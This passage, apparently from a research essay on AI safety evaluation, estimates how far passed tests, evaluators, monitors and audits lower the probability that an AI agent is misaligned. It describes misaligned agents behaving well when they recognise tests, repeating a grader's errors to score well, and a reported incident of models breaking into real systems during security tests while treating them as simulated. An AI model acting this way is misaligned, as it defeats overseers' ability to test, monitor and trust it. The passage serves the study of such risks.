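All these calculations assume that the agent doesn't change its behaviour when tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, start with even odds that a coding assistant is misaligned and assume that a misaligned one writes insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of misalignment is below one in 20,000. But if one in ten misaligned assistants behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the probability can't fall below 9%. Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishable hypotheses are the extreme case, with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

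Developers and outside reviewers already disagree about how likely a misaligned model is to pass an alignment assessment. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" and did not believe that the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened.

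### Which observations separate the two hypotheses

The table compares what genuine alignment and silent misalignment each predict.

| Observation | Genuine alignment predicts | Silent misalignment predicts | How well it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training evaluator | High | High | Barely |
| Verdicts of several judges with similar origins | Agreement that the work is good | The same | Barely |
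| Behaviour in tests the agent can recognise | Good | Good | Barely |
| The agent's own account of its alignment | Favourable | Usually favourable | Barely |
| Answers where the evaluator is known to be wrong | Mostly correct | Often repeat the evaluator's error | Well, for errors of the kinds tested |
| Gap between evaluator and anchor scores as optimisation pressure rises | Stays small | Widens | Well, if the anchor doesn't share the error |
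| Replacement of the evaluator by one of different origin | Score changes about as much as the starting agent's | Score falls more than the starting agent's | Moderately |
| Internal evidence | No sign that the agent tracks its grader | Such signs in some cases, none if the fault is a habit | Moderately if found, barely if absent |
| Outcomes after release | Failures about as common as tests predicted | More failures than predicted | Well for visible harm, but late |

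Cases where the evaluator is known to be wrong are good tests because aligned and misaligned agents would tend to answer them differently. If an aligned agent repeats the evaluator's mistake in 10% of such cases and a misaligned one in 60%, each correct answer divides the odds of misalignment by 2.25. Correct answers on five unrelated mistakes would lower the probability of misalignment from the 20% prior to 0.4%, but five correct answers about the same mistake would count for little more than one.

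The anchor is useful for measuring the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy. In the worked example, this gap grew from 3 points to 18 as the pass rate rose from 73% to 98% and true accuracy rose from 70% to 80%. The rise in accuracy would look reassuring by itself. Selection normally widens the gap somewhat even when errors are purely random, so a gap that recurs on one kind of answer is better evidence of a shared error.

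Replacing the evaluator needs a similar control, since the new one may just be stricter. Developers should have both evaluators score the agent before and after training, then compare how far each score drops under the new evaluator. A new evaluator that shares the old one's error would show no extra drop for the trained agent.

Internal evidence can be decisive when it leads to something auditors can check, as it did when they found the planted documents about reward models, but more often it is suggestive. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, analysis of the model's activations only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state.

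These incidents also show how real outcomes can overturn a record of passed tests. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the most serious case, the model repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read such reasoning, but they missed the case because they accepted it too, so the agent and monitor would have shared the error.

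Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Four is a small sample, so finding them all shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. This assumes the known ones are typical.

### If the priors and miss rates are guesses

Nobody knows the true prior or the share of misaligned agents that every layer misses, so the arithmetic may make guesses look more precise than they are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will remain part of dependability arguments. Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesses, because anyone who decides to release an agent implicitly relies on some estimate of both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety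 cases* (2025) argues that probabilities help developers find the doubts that matter most.

Choosing cautious numbers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommend stating all the available information openly. Developers can also vary the inputs and see which conclusions change. The next table keeps three layers that each miss 30% of misaligned agents. The figure in brackets is the limit however many such layers are added.

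| Invisible to every layer | 5% prior | 20% prior | 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% (0%) | 0.7% (0%) | 2.6% (0%) |
| 1% | 0.2% (0.05%) | 0.9% (0.2%) | 3.4% (1.0%) |
| 10% | 0.6% (0.5%) | 2.7% (2.4%) | 9.9% (9.1%) |
| 30% | 1.6% (1.6%) | 7.0% (7.0%) | 23% (23%) |

The final probability does not survive. It runs from 0.1% to 23%, so a developer who announces "0.7%" is mostly reporting assumptions.

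Other conclusions don't depend on the prior. If a share $c$ of misaligned agents is invisible to one kind of layer, layers of that kind can't cut the odds of misalignment by more than a factor of $1/c$. Observations that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change the odds. Treating coinciding misses as independent makes the odds look too low, by a factor of 11 if three layers each miss 30% of misaligned agents and 100 if each misses 10%, so the mistake is worse with better layers.

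Whether it is better to add a fourth layer or reduce the invisible share depends on the inputs. In the original example, a fourth layer lowers the probability from 2.7% to 2.5%, while halving the invisible share lowers it to 1.5%. But if each layer misses 60% and only 1% of misaligned agents are invisible, the fourth layer helps far more.

Developers may not need a precise probability of misalignment to decide whether to release a model. Kaur argues that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, developers should release only when the odds of misalignment are below 1 to 100. Starting from a 20% prior probability of misalignment, three independent passes meet this standard, but no number of passes can meet it if more than 4% of misaligned agents are invisible to the tests.

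Planted faults can help to estimate the share of misaligned agents that every layer of checks misses, but catching every planted fault only sets an upper limit on that share. If a set of layers caught all 56 models in AuditBench, the limit for similar models would be about 5%, at 95% confidence. Those models contain only 14 different behaviours, though. If models with the same behaviour are caught or missed together, the limit is 19%, and developers could claim no more than about a fivefold cut in the odds that an agent is misaligned. To show that the share is below 1%, developers would need layers that catch every one of about 300 independently misaligned agents that resemble naturally misaligned ones.
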